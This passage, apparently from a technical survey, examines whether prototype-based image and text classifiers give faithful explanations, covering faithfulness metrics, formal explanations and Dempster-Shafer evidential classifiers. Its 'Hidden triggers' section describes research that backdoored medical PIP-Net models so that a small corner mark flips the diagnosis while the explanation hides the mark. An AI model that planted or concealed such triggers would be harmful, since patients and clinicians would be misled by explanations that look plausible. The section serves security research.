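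One of the network's four prototypes decodes to a clear 0, and the twelve test images nearest to it are all zeros that the network classified correctly. But when García-Cuesta and colleagues converted the last-layer weights into votes, 66 percent of this prototype's vote went to "other digits".

The network can still be right because it multiplies the squared distance to each prototype by a weight for each class. A vote of 66 percent means that every unit of squared distance from this prototype shifts the balance by about 0.66 in favour of "zero", so being far from the picture of a zero counts toward "zero". When an image is very close to the prototype, that prototype contributes almost nothing in either direction, and the prediction depends on the other three. A user who saw only the nearest prototype would think it explained the prediction, even though it had almost no effect.

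Li, Liu and colleagues had already noticed a prototype that looked like a 2 but supported 7 and 8 more strongly than 2. A second experiment by García-Cuesta and colleagues suggests why a prototype's decoded image may not match the class it supports most. They chose the prototypes at random, kept them fixed, and trained the rest of the network on all ten digits. Accuracy was about the same as with learned prototypes, and the random prototypes also decoded to sharp digits. The encoder and decoder had evidently adapted to the fixed prototypes. A sharp image therefore shows that the decoder can produce a digit from that point in the latent space, but it is only weak evidence of what the prototype does in the classification.

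The finding applies less directly to ProtoPNet, which has no decoder and starts with a positive weight between each prototype and its own class. It is also limited to small images of digits. But it is a good reason to show the weights with the pictures.

### Bird classifiers with car prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, replaced the prototypes of trained bird classifiers with patches from photographs of cars. They used ProtoViT, the vision transformer in which a prototype consists of up to four small vectors. For each prototype, they chose the car patches with the most similar feature vectors. After replacing the prototypes, they retrained the last layer. They did the same with photographs of bird species that were not in the training data. The table shows the accuracy on the original bird species.

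| Vision transformer | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

The classifiers still recognise birds well by comparing them with cars, with performance drops of 1.5 to 6.7 points. In one explanation, the most important match is between a bird's eye and a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. In others, blue feathers match blue paintwork.

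This result is possible because the last layer receives one activation per prototype and can learn any set of weights. As long as the activations differ enough between species, what the prototypes depict does not affect accuracy. The search also picked the car patches closest to the old prototypes, so the new prototypes were as near to the original positions as the car photographs allowed.

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are not interpretable by design and that people see meaning in them through confirmation bias, the tendency to notice what fits an expectation. The experiment strongly supports the narrower claim that high accuracy is no evidence that the prototypes mean anything. It is weaker evidence about prototypes that come from ordinary training and have not been replaced. A user who saw headlights in the explanation of a bird would also realise that something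 was wrong. The version with unfamiliar birds is more worrying, because the displayed patches would look reasonable.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a network so that a particular mark in the image changes the prediction. In principle, a prototype explanation should expose the backdoor by highlighting the mark. Baniecki and Biecek tested this with PIP-Net on two medical tasks, classifying skin lesions as benign or malignant and classifying bone X-rays as normal or abnormal.

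They trained the networks further so that a small mark in a corner of the image would reverse the diagnosis. In one version, the training also kept the explanation close to that of the unmarked image. In the other, it let the explanation change, which produced convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis.

The mark changed the prediction in 75 to 91 percent of cases in the first version and in 78 to 97 percent in the second. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0 to about 6 points. In the successful examples, the explanation highlighted plausible parts of the lesion or the bone and left out the mark. The disguise sometimes failed, and the explanation then highlighted the mark. Looking through all of the network's prototypes did not reveal the mark, because their pictures come from images without it.

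The attacker in these experiments has full access to the network and its training, so the results matter most to people who get a model from a source they do not fully trust. But even without an attacker, when Baniecki and Biecek gave the medical networks photographs of birds, the networks treated about 65 percent of them as familiar and never used PIP-Net's option to abstain.

Baniecki and Biecek recommend concept bottleneck models for applications where security matters. These models learn from labelled examples to predict named attributes, such as "red throat", and then predict the class from those attributes. They don't use projection onto training patches, so nobody can swap the prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek also expect backdoors to be easier to find, because a person can compare the named attributes with the image.

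This is an argument rather than a result, because they did not attack a concept bottleneck model. They say that no one had yet studied backdoors in these models, though they cite work in which small input changes disturbed them. Names can also mislead. A unit labelled "red throat" could respond to something that usually accompanies red throats in the training data, and the label would hide this as effectively as a picture does.

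### What better training can fix

Much of this evidence concerns instability, which training can reduce. Hoffmann and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that already contain crafted noise. The share of photographs in which they could move a match fell from 99.5 to 34.0 percent with ResNet-18 and from 93.0 to 27.0 percent with ResNet-34. However, accuracy on clean images also fell, from 75.8 to 56.3 percent and from 79.6 to 58.8 percent respectively. Random compression reduced accuracy far less. PINet became more robust to random noise while remaining more accurate than its competitors on clean images.

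These improvements count against the view that prototype explanations are inherently fragile, but each protects against a disturbance the developer anticipated. None helps the user understand what a prototype stands for, because a match can be stable and still depend on the colour of the feet when the user thinks it depends on their shape. Training also can't protect against someone who controls it, as in the backdoor experiments.

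### How people read the prototypes

Experiments with people can test whether users misread prototypes in practice. Baniecki and Biecek trace their concern about confirmation bias partly to *HIVE*, a large 2022 human study by Kim, Meister and colleagues. It compared prototype networks with Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that produces heat maps. Michalski and colleagues cite the same study when they observe that users often struggle to identify what a prototype means. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) extended such tests from the prototypes to the whole decision-making process, measuring how well people can interpret it.

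Michalski and colleagues asked whether users can repair a confusing prototype. Their method, YoursProtoP, starts from a trained PIP-Net. When a user decides a prototype mixes two features, such as a head and a wing, the method copies the prototype and freezes the rest of the network. It then trains the original on the patches the user assigned to the first feature and the copy on those assigned to the second.

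The study recruited 54 people through an online platform, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Each participant saw ten prototypes, displayed as sets of patches, and decided whether each one was inconsistent. If so, the participant sorted its patches into "Concept A", "Concept B" and "Something Else". The network then split the prototype during the session, and the participant judged whether the two new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

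| Images | Judged inconsistent | More consistent after the split | Agreement between users | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7 percent | 88.3 percent | 89 percent | 6 min 9 s |
| Cars | 86.1 percent | 84.2 percent | 87 percent | 9 min 45 s |
| Pets | 70.6 percent | 80.4 percent | 50 percent | 7 min 58 s |

An automatic procedure selected the ten PIP-Net prototypes whose patches fell into the most dissimilar groups. The first column shows that this procedure finds prototypes that people also consider mixed, but it does not mean that nine out of ten of all PIP-Net prototypes for birds are confusing. Users largely agreed on how to sort the patches for birds and cars. They agreed only half of the time for pets, perhaps because some of those prototypes mixed more than two features.

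Only the people who had just done the sorting judged whether the split helped, and the study had no comparison group that saw a random split. However, an automatic measurement on the birds also supports the improvement. When the selection procedure also chose the two groups, the share of patches that showed the same body part rose from 0.84 to 0.90, with no loss of accuracy. On computer-generated birds, however, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew.

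The participants judged only whether sets of patches belonged together, not whether a prediction was right. The study therefore cannot show whether tidier prototypes help people notice the network's mistakes or make them more willing to trust a wrong answer.

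## Do the prototypes shown account for the decision?

A ProtoPNet for birds scores each species by adding up 2,000 weighted activations, but the user usually sees only a few matches. Even if each match shown highlights the right region and has a clear meaning, the ones left out may have determined the result.

### Removing prototypes and keeping them

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure how much of a decision a selection of prototypes accounts for. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the network's confidence when researchers remove the selected prototypes. Sufficiency is the fall when they keep only those prototypes. A good selection has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

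Both measures were first used on highlighted words in text. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, applied them to prototypes. Their network, proto-lm, adds a prototype layer to a language model such as BERT, and each prototype stands for a whole training text instead of a part of one. They removed a prototype by setting its last-layer weights to zero. If f is the original score of the predicted class, their formulas are

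comprehensiveness = (f − f without the selection) / f

sufficiency = (f − f with only the selection) / f

In the earlier European goldfinch example, the top three prototypes contributed 14.9 of the total score of 33.2, so their comprehensiveness is 0.45 and their sufficiency is 0.55. When the score is a plain weighted sum, the two measures always add up to 1, because the other prototypes contribute the rest of the score. Sufficiency therefore adds no information beyond comprehensiveness when both are computed on class scores, as in these formulas.

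The two measures differ when computed on probabilities, but they can overstate how well the prototypes shown account for the decision. Suppose the strongest rival species scores 25 and the goldfinch's top three prototypes contribute nothing to that score. Without those three, the goldfinch's score drops to 18.3 and its probability falls from nearly 1 to about 0.001. With only those three, the rival's score is zero and the goldfinch's probability is again close to 1. The three prototypes do almost perfectly on both measures, although more than half of the goldfinch's score came from other prototypes.

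Xie and colleagues removed or kept between 1 and 50 percent of the prototypes, starting with either the most or the least similar ones, and averaged the results over four text tasks. Confidence fell further as they removed more of the most similar prototypes, and fell less as they kept more of them. Removing the least similar ones made little difference. They took this as evidence of faithfulness, but the evidence is weak because similarity is one of the two factors in each prototype's contribution. The test also covered more prototypes than a user would see. In a network with 1,000 prototypes, the smallest selection contains ten, but participants in their user study saw five.

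In that study, three workers per example predicted the network's output for 50 examples from each of two tasks. On film reviews, they were right 90 percent of the time with the five most similar prototypes and 87.3 percent with the best of three post-hoc methods, a difference of about four answers in 150. With randomly chosen prototypes, they were right only 42.3 percent of the time, worse than guessing between the two classes, so the random prototypes seem to have misled them. The study shows that people can use the displayed texts to predict the output, but not that the network used those texts.

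### Two gaps in prototype language models

Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* that the proto-lm experiment tested the wrong thing. Xie also led the work on proto-lm. They look for violations of two conditions that any faithful explanation must meet, rather than measuring faithfulness with a score. The first condition, from the general definition of faithfulness, is that an explanation must reflect everything that determines the output. The second, from ProtoPNet, is that a displayed training example must be identical to the prototype in latent space.

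They found that proto-lm and ProtoTEx, a similar network from 2022, violate the first condition when they choose which prototypes to show. Both rank prototypes by closeness alone and ignore the last-layer weights. A prototype with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 0.45 to the class score. Another with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 2 contributes 1.2, but the networks would show the first. Negative weights add to the confusion because they allow reasoning by exclusion, as in ProtoPNet.

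The second condition fails because these networks leave out projection. They show the training text nearest to each prototype but do not move the prototype to match it, so the displayed text plays no part in the computation. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between each prototype and its text on two datasets and found that it was never zero. This proves that the two differ, but not that they differ by much, because distance in latent space does not measure how much the similarity scores would change if the text replaced the prototype. The mismatch does explain why Koulogeorge and colleagues object to the earlier test by Xie and colleagues, which removed prototype vectors rather than the texts that users see and so could not show whether those texts represent the vectors.

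The proposed remedy, Faithful Alignment, has two parts:

- Faithful Retrieval ranks the prototypes by weight times similarity and removes negative weights.
- Faithful Projection replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded training text, as ProtoPNet does with image patches.

Koulogeorge and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy with up to five language models and five tasks. ProtoPatient, a network that diagnoses patients from clinical notes, has one prototype per class and no last-layer weights. The table gives changes in percentage points.

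| Network | Average change | Largest loss | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| proto-lm | +0.72 | −5.5 | +9.7 |
| ProtoTEx | −2.94 | −14.5 | +2.3 |
| ProtoPatient | +0.64 | −4.1 | +4.3 |

They describe the losses as minor, which is fair on average for proto-lm and ProtoPatient but not for ProtoTEx. With one language model, ProtoTEx's accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 77.6 to 63.1 percent. They suspect projection is riskier for ProtoTEx because it does not assign prototypes to classes beforehand, so a prototype may be projected onto a text from a different class.

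The ban on negative weights may also be a cause. According to Koulogeorge and colleagues, ProtoTEx multiplies its weights by raw distances, which grow as two texts become less alike. With only positive weights, a prototype then adds more to a class's score the farther it is from the input. The largest contributions would come from texts unlike the input, which is the reasoning by exclusion that the ban was meant to prevent.

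The experiments did not measure whether Faithful Alignment makes explanations more faithful. Koulogeorge and colleagues argue that comparing faithfulness before and after would be meaningless, because the displayed texts have no role in the original networks. Projection gives the texts a role by construction, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency would then apply to the examples users see. But the language model that encodes the texts remains as opaque as before.

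They also say they know of no unfaithful prototype networks for images, but the same two gaps can occur in image networks. ProtoSolo omits projection, and ProtoPNet explanations often list the most activated prototypes regardless of their weights.

### Deleting the strongest concepts

Results for image networks show how much the ranking matters. In *Beyond Patches*, Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues (2025) introduced PCMNet, which replaces fixed patches with larger regions that it learns to find, such as a car's lights or a bird's wings. It groups the features of each region within each class and uses the centre of each group as a prototype, which they call a concept. A mostly sparse last layer turns the similarities to these concepts into class scores.

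One study deleted the one to five strongest concepts or prototypes in several networks and measured the drop in performance. The paper calls this a drop in confidence in one place and a drop in accuracy in another. The study ranked the prototypes once by activation and once by contribution (activation times weight). The table shows the drops on bird photographs, in percent.

| Network | Top 1 by activation | Top 5 by activation | Top 1 by contribution | Top 5 by contribution |
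|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 1.2 | 52.0 | 9.4 | 75.5 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt | 0.0 | 54.1 | 5.1 | 92.8 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| PCMNet | 41.8 | 75.2 | 55.1 | 89.9 |

For PIP-Net with ResNet-50, removing the five most activated prototypes barely changed the result, but removing the five that contributed most almost destroyed it. A user shown the most activated prototypes would therefore have seen almost nothing that affected the result. This supports Koulogeorge and colleagues' rule to rank prototypes by contribution, which a developer can follow without retraining the network.

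Alehdaghi and colleagues treat a larger drop after removing concepts as a sign of greater faithfulness. PCMNet has by far the largest drop when they remove one concept, although PIP-Net with ConvNeXt has a larger drop than PCMNet when they remove five chosen by contribution. But the size of the drop depends mostly on how concentrated the decision is. If ten prototypes contribute equally, removing one takes away only a tenth of the score, even if the explanation is accurate. In PCMNet's tests on birds, the drop from removing one concept fell from 71.4 to 53.0 percent when the number of regions rose from four to eight. The decision was spread over more concepts, which made the drop smaller without making the explanation less accurate.

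The test also omits part of PCMNet's decision. The network adds features from outside its learned regions directly to the class scores so that useful detail isn't lost. These features have no prototype, so no list of concepts can account for what they contribute.

### Removing parts from synthetic birds

Setting a prototype's weight to zero changes the network, not the image, so it shows what the prototype contributed to the sum but not which part of the bird was responsible. Researchers can test for the responsible part with FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds that Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth introduced in 2023. Each class has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, and the program can redraw a bird without one of them, which avoids the blotches that deleting pixels leaves.

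One test compares the importance an explanation gives each part of the bird with the drop in the class score when that part is missing. Others check whether the prediction changes when only the parts marked as important are kept (sufficiency) or when those parts are removed (comprehensiveness).

To run the tests on a prototype network, researchers have to convert its pictures into importance scores for parts. The original benchmark used boxes for ProtoPNet and importance maps for the other methods. In 2024, Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński compared the boxes with ProtoPNet's own similarity maps, found that the choice changed ProtoPNet's benchmark scores substantially, and recommended the maps. A low benchmark score can therefore reflect how the pictures were converted as well as the network.

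Removing a whole part can't show whether its colour or its shape mattered. The separate parts of a drawn bird are also easier to isolate than the overlapping features of a real one.

### Explanations that guarantee the class

Deletion tests measure how much a selection matters for one image. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's activations or distances to prototypes that guarantees the predicted class, so any other image for which the same facts hold must get the same class. Soria and colleagues look for sets that would lose this guarantee if any one fact were dropped.

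Suppose class A has one prototype and class B has two, and each activation counts toward its own class with a weight of 1. An image scores 8 on A's prototype and 3 and 2 on B's, so A wins by 8 to 5. An explanation that shows only the best match gives the 8 and implies that no other prototype scored higher. From that alone, a reader can't rule out that both of B's prototypes also scored 8, which would give B a total of 16. If the explanation also shows B's top score of 3, the reader knows that B's other prototype scored at most 3, so B's total is at most 6 and A must win.

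With other weights, the method checks the worst case for each rival class. It gives every prototype that favours the rival the highest activation the listed facts allow, and every prototype that favours the predicted class the lowest. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the list is complete. The check is simple arithmetic because the last layer is a weighted sum.

Soria and colleagues build the lists in three ways:

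- **Top-k** adds prototypes in order of activation, as in the example. Every unlisted activation then lies between zero and the lowest listed one.
- **Triangle inequality** lists distances between individual patches and prototypes. If a patch is 0.1 from one prototype, and a second prototype is 1.0 from the first, the patch must be between 0.9 and 1.1 from the second. ProtoPNet's formula turns this into a similarity score between 0.60 and 0.80.
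- **Hypersphere intersection** combines several distances. If two prototypes are 6 units apart and a patch is 5 from each, the patch lies where two spheres meet. That region fits inside a sphere of radius 4 around the midpoint. If a third prototype is 10 from the midpoint, the patch must be between 6 and 14 from it.

After building a list from distances, the program tries removing each entry in turn and keeps only the necessary ones, but a different list could still be shorter. Top-k finds the shortest list that follows the order of the activations.

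### How long the guaranteed explanations are

Soria and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class on each of seven image collections. Flowers contains photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, and Pets contains photographs of 37 breeds of cats and dogs. The table gives the average number of entries, where an entry is an activation for top-k and a patch–prototype pair for the triangle inequality.

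| Images | Top-k, all | Top-k, correct | Top-k, wrong | Triangle, correct | Triangle, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled | 6.2 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Flowers | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,634 |
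| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

Ten activations were enough on average only for the digits. *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations*, an earlier workshop paper by Soria, Chihani and colleagues, tested a less accurate bird network. Ten activations were never enough for that network, and the average number required was 427.

The two kinds of entries are not directly comparable, because a pair covers only one of the 49 grid cells, while an activation limits the similarity in all of them. If each activation counts as 49 pairs, top-k needs about 10,600 pairs for a correctly classified bird, compared with 671 for the triangle inequality. For wrongly classified birds, the triangle inequality needs all 98,000 pairs in the network.

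The hypersphere method was supposed to give tighter limits but often did worse. It needed 675 pairs for the digits, and on the four larger collections it exceeded a two-day time limit. Soria and colleagues note that numerical errors in standard software sometimes forced them to use looser limits, which can lengthen the lists.

Top-k lists are so long when there are many classes because they must rule out even rivals with no listed prototypes. With ten prototypes per species and weights of 1, such a rival could score up to ten times the lowest listed activation. The list must therefore continue until that activation is no higher than the average for the predicted species' ten prototypes. By then it includes every prototype that scores above this average, whatever its species. Many of the 2,000 bird prototypes respond to wings or heads that several species share, so the list may include hundreds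 of them.

Wrong predictions had longer explanations than correct ones in every collection whose sample included errors. Soria and colleagues suggest that length could measure uncertainty. This is plausible, because more facts are needed to secure a class's lead when it is narrow. But calculating the lead takes much less computation, and they did not test whether length predicts errors better than the lead does.

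### Beyond Euclidean distance

Two of the three methods rely on Euclidean distance, which many newer networks have replaced. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, adapted them to other measures of similarity:

- For cosine similarity, they use angles. If a patch is 20 degrees from one prototype, and that prototype is 90 degrees from another, the patch is between 70 and 110 degrees from the second. Its cosine similarity to it then lies between −0.34 and 0.34.
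- For PIP-Net, they use the rule that the shares in each grid cell add up to 1. If the listed prototypes take 0.9 of a cell, no other can have more than 0.1. Alternatively, they list every prototype with a nonzero weight for the predicted class, which fixes that class's score exactly, and then limit the rivals.
- For prototypes that represent bell-shaped distributions, they convert the score back into a distance, using the width of each distribution.
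- For ProtoPool, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity from its maximum, they limit both quantities and combine the extremes.

The table shows the shortest average list of activations for each network. TesNet uses cosine similarity, and the Gaussian network uses bell-shaped prototypes.

| Network | Flowers | Pets | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 199 | 99 | 314 |
| ProtoPool | not tested | not tested | 67 |
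| PIP-Net | 103 | 30 | 18 |
| TesNet | 295 | about 16 | 58 |
| Gaussian | 257 | 63 | 95 |

Soria and colleagues credit PIP-Net with the shortest explanations on all three collections, but their figures imply that TesNet's were shorter on Pets, where its average list contained 4.4 percent of the prototypes. They attribute PIP-Net's short lists to its sparse last layer without negative weights, a kind of layer that Faithful Retrieval also favours. PIP-Net's lists for the birds varied widely in length, with a mean of 18 prototypes and a standard deviation of 38, so many photographs must need only a few prototypes and some need far more.

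They recommend comparing networks by relative size, the share of all possible entries that the list contains. One of PIP-Net's methods does very well on this measure, at 0.1 to 0.2 percent, but a user would still have to read 190 pairs for pets and 250 for flowers.

### What a very long explanation implies

Soria and colleagues concede that people can't use explanations this long. They see this as a finding about prototype networks, not a weakness of their method, and say it limits how far the networks can be called interpretable. In the workshop paper, they suggest that the latent space may be too disorganised for short guarantees, with prototypes of different classes not clearly separated.

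The long lists show that a few matches are not generally a complete reason for a ProtoPNet decision, because another image with the same matches could get a different class. Someone who learns from several explanations that "this head means goldfinch" may therefore be wrong about the next bird with an equally good match.

However, the lists may be longer than real photographs require. The worst-case check allows every unlisted prototype to reach its limit at the same time, but perhaps no photograph could produce that combination. Soria and colleagues say that some samples match a short explanation and belong to a different class, but the calculation shows only that such a combination of activations is not excluded, not that any image has it.

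Many users also don't need a guarantee against every other species. To find out why a ProtoPNet chose a goldfinch over one particular sparrow, a user can compare the activations of the ten prototypes for each species. If the weights connecting prototypes to other species' scores are close to zero, these 20 activations account for nearly all of the difference between the two scores. They don't rule out the other 198 species, but the network's scores for that image already do. Twenty activations are still many more than a typical explanation shows, though a person can read them.

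The guarantee also starts from the activations, and Soria and colleagues state that it assumes the feature extractor encodes the image properly. If a head prototype responds to traces of image compression, the listed activations still guarantee the class, but the user will misunderstand why the model chose it.

### When prototypes duplicate one another

Duplicates make all these results harder to interpret. Suppose five nearly identical wing prototypes each contribute 4 to a score of 20, and a rival class scores 10. Removing one prototype leaves 16 and does not change the prediction, so the wing seems unimportant. Removing all five leaves 0, and the rival wins. Alehdaghi and colleagues found a similar pattern in ProtoPNet and PIP-Net, with small drops after removing one prototype and large drops after removing five. Duplicates could produce this pattern, but so could five different features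 that matter equally, and a deletion test on prototypes cannot distinguish the two cases. An explanation that shows all five duplicates also looks more complete than it is, because the user learns about only one feature.

Training can encourage duplicate prototypes, even without the prototype collapse described earlier. Xie and colleagues counted how many of proto-lm's 1,000 prototypes had a nearest training text that no other prototype shared. The number was highest when training pulled each text toward only one prototype. When training pulled each text toward more prototypes, the number dropped considerably, while accuracy rose slightly.

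The methods for guaranteed explanations differ in how they handle duplicate prototypes. Top-k lists five identical prototypes as five separate facts. With the triangle inequality, a patch's distance to one of them determines its distance to the other four, so the list needs only one entry for that patch. Removing a part from a synthetic bird also avoids counting duplicates separately, because all five wing prototypes lose their match when the wing disappears.

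## Classifiers that treat each prototype as a piece of evidence

ProtoPNet computes a non-negative activation for every prototype, but softmax then discards the overall level. *A neural network classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory* (Thierry Denœux, 2000) had already described a network that keeps it. Each prototype provides evidence that weakens with its distance from the input. The network uses these distances to compute the belief assigned to each class and the belief left unassigned, so the same prototypes can explain the prediction and the uncertainty.

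### Belief in sets of classes

A mass function divides one unit of belief among sets of classes. Denœux (2026), in *Evidential Machine Learning*, interprets the mass of a set as the probability that the evidence shows only that the true class is in that set. For an X-ray that could show pneumonia, bronchitis or healthy lungs, the evidence might justify a mass of 0.5 on pneumonia, 0.3 on "pneumonia or bronchitis" and 0.2 on all three.

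The belief in a class or set is the total mass of the sets that lie inside it, and its plausibility is the total mass of the sets that overlap it. Pneumonia has a belief of 0.5 and a plausibility of 1, because every set that has mass includes pneumonia. Healthy lungs have a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.2.

Ten classes already form 1,023 non-empty sets. Denœux's network avoids this growth by assigning mass only to the single classes and the full set, which means "any class". The mass on the full set plays the same role as vacuity in evidential deep learning.

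### From distance to support

A prototype at distance d from the input provides a support of

s = β exp(−γd²)

where β, between 0 and 1, is the most support the prototype can give, and γ controls how quickly the support falls with distance. With β = 1 and γ = 1, squared distances of 0.22, 0.69, 3.0 and 3.9 give supports of about 0.8, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.02.

Each prototype also has a degree of membership in every class, and these degrees add up to 1. The prototype divides s among the classes in proportion to its memberships and assigns the remaining 1 − s to "any class". If s is 0.8 and the memberships are 0.75 and 0.25, the two classes get masses of 0.6 and 0.2, and "any class" gets 0.2. A distant prototype has an s close to 0, so it adds almost nothing for or against any class. In the early digit network with a decoder, by contrast, a large distance from one prototype could count as support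 for another class.

Training adjusts the prototypes' positions, their memberships and the values of β and γ. The standard loss Denœux gives is the squared error of the class probabilities plus a penalty on the sum of the β values, which weakens unneeded prototypes. *Evidential distance-based classifier (neural-network version)*, the software page of his laboratory (UMR CNRS 7253), describes the prototypes as a summary of the training set.

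### Combining two prototypes

Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the classes that both masses cover. The product of a mass on class A and a mass on "any class" goes to A. A mass on A and a mass on B have no class in common, so their product counts as conflict. The rule discards the total conflict, κ, and divides the other products by 1 − κ so that they add up to 1.

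The table applies the rule to two inputs, with one prototype for class A and one for class B.

| | Supports 0.8 and 0.5 | Supports 0.05 and 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Product for class A | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 |
| Product for class B | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 |
| Product for "any class" | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931 |
| Conflict κ | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 |
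| Final mass of class A | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Final mass of class B | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Final mass of "any class" | 0.17 | 0.93 |

If a classifier divided each support by their sum, class A would get 0.62 for the first input and 0.71 for the second, so the classifier would be more confident about the input that resembles neither prototype. Dempster's rule leaves 93 percent of the belief unassigned for that input. One reason Denœux (2002) gives for using belief functions is that they represent ignorance, when an input is unlike all the training examples, separately from conflicting information.

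### Tracing belief, conflict and ignorance to prototypes

With more than two prototypes, the rule combines the first two, then combines the result with the third, and so on. The order does not matter. Suppose each prototype supports only one class, and let W be the sum of −ln(1 − s) over a class's prototypes, where s is a prototype's support. The ratio of the class's final mass to the mass of "any class" is exp(W) − 1. A support of 0.8 adds 1.61 to W and a support of 0.5 adds 0.69, so a user can rank the prototypes by their contributions.

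Removing one prototype at a time shows each one's effect on the whole output. In this example, class A has two prototypes, with supports of 0.7 and 0.2, and class B has one, with a support of 0.5.

| Prototypes used | Class A | Class B | Any class | Conflict κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Without A's 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Without A's 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
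| Without B's 0.5 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The prototype with a support of 0.7 accounts for most of the belief in A. The conflict comes mainly from that prototype and B's, and removing B's prototype eliminates it. No single prototype causes ignorance, because ignorance remains only when every prototype gives little support. The explanation for ignorance is therefore the closest prototype and its support. If that support is only 0.05, all the other prototypes give less.

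A user needs to see κ as well as the final masses, because the division removes the conflict from those masses. Supports of 0.99 for A and 0.99 for B give final masses of 0.4975 each and 0.005 for "any class", although the two prototypes contradict each other almost completely. Class overlap can appear without conflict. A single prototype with a support of 0.8 and equal memberships in two classes gives masses of 0.4 to each class and 0.2 to "any class", and κ is 0 because there is no other prototype to conflict with.

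### The prototype layer in deep networks

How useful these distances are depends on the features. Tong, Xu and Denœux (2021), in *An evidential classifier based on Dempster-Shafer theory and deep learning*, replaced the softmax stage of deep networks with the prototype layer and trained the prototypes and the feature extractor together. Accuracy hardly changed on CIFAR-10, rising from 89.6 to 89.8 percent and from 93.5 to 93.6 percent with two convolutional networks, and falling from 99.2 to 99.1 percent with a vision transformer. The gains were larger for classifying recordings of city sounds (0.9 to 1.3 points) and relationships between words (0.7 to 0.9 points).

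Tong and colleagues also added a final layer that can output a set of classes. A correct single class has a utility of 1, a wrong one has a utility of 0, and a set that contains the correct class has a utility in between, which the user sets through a tolerance for imprecise answers. With a tolerance of 0.8, a pair that contains the correct class has a utility of 0.8, and a set of three that contains it has a utility of 0.68. The layer outputs the answer with the highest expected utility.

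The belief assigned to "any class" complicates this choice because it could support or contradict an answer. A pessimism setting determines how much weight to give the worst and best cases. In the two-class examples above, "A or B" always scores 0.8, while "A" scores between 0.67 and 0.83 for the first input and between 0.05 and 0.98 for the second. The decision can therefore be the same for both inputs even though their masses differ clearly. A fully optimistic setting selects "A" for both, even though the second input resembles neither prototype, and a fully pessimistic setting selects "A or B" for both.

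Tong and colleagues give these answers for three CIFAR-10 images.

| Tolerance | Image of a cat | Image of a dog | Image of an automobile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | dog | dog | airplane |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | cat or dog | cat or dog | airplane |
| 0.9 | cat or dog | cat or dog | cat, deer, dog or horse |
| 1.0 | any class | any class | any class |

Set answers correct the error on the cat but make the correct answer for the dog less precise. They help with the automobile only when the answer includes every class. The network assigns no mass to pairs of classes, so the answer "cat or dog" comes from its separate beliefs in the two classes and the reward for imprecision.

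At a tolerance of 0.8, the version with the vision transformer answered with a set of classes for 14.2 percent of the test images. When Tong and colleagues allowed only four sets of frequently confused animals, such as "deer or horse", the share fell to 13.2 percent.

With tolerances between 0.7 and 0.9, the evidential networks rejected many images of unfamiliar classes by assigning them to "any class", whereas the softmax networks did not. The evidential networks rejected more handwritten digits than photographs from CIFAR-100, which look more like the training images. Tong and colleagues chose the pessimism setting using training images, which all belong to known classes, so it may not be the best setting for rejecting images of unfamiliar classes.

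Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, used the same layer to classify radar pulses. Rejecting uncertain cases raised recall on the remaining ones by up to 46 percent when the noise was a hundred times as strong as the signal. They use 1 minus the highest expected utility as their uncertainty score and call it epistemic. But the score is 0.5 when two classes have masses of 0.5 each, even though no belief is unassigned. The gain in recall shows that the score can find unreliable predictions, but not that it isolates missing knowledge.

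### Medical uses

Most of the medical work concerns segmentation, in which a network classifies every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (Ling Huang, 2023) places prototypes in the latent space of such a network to compute a mass function for each voxel. A map of the mass assigned to "any class" shows where the network lacks evidence.

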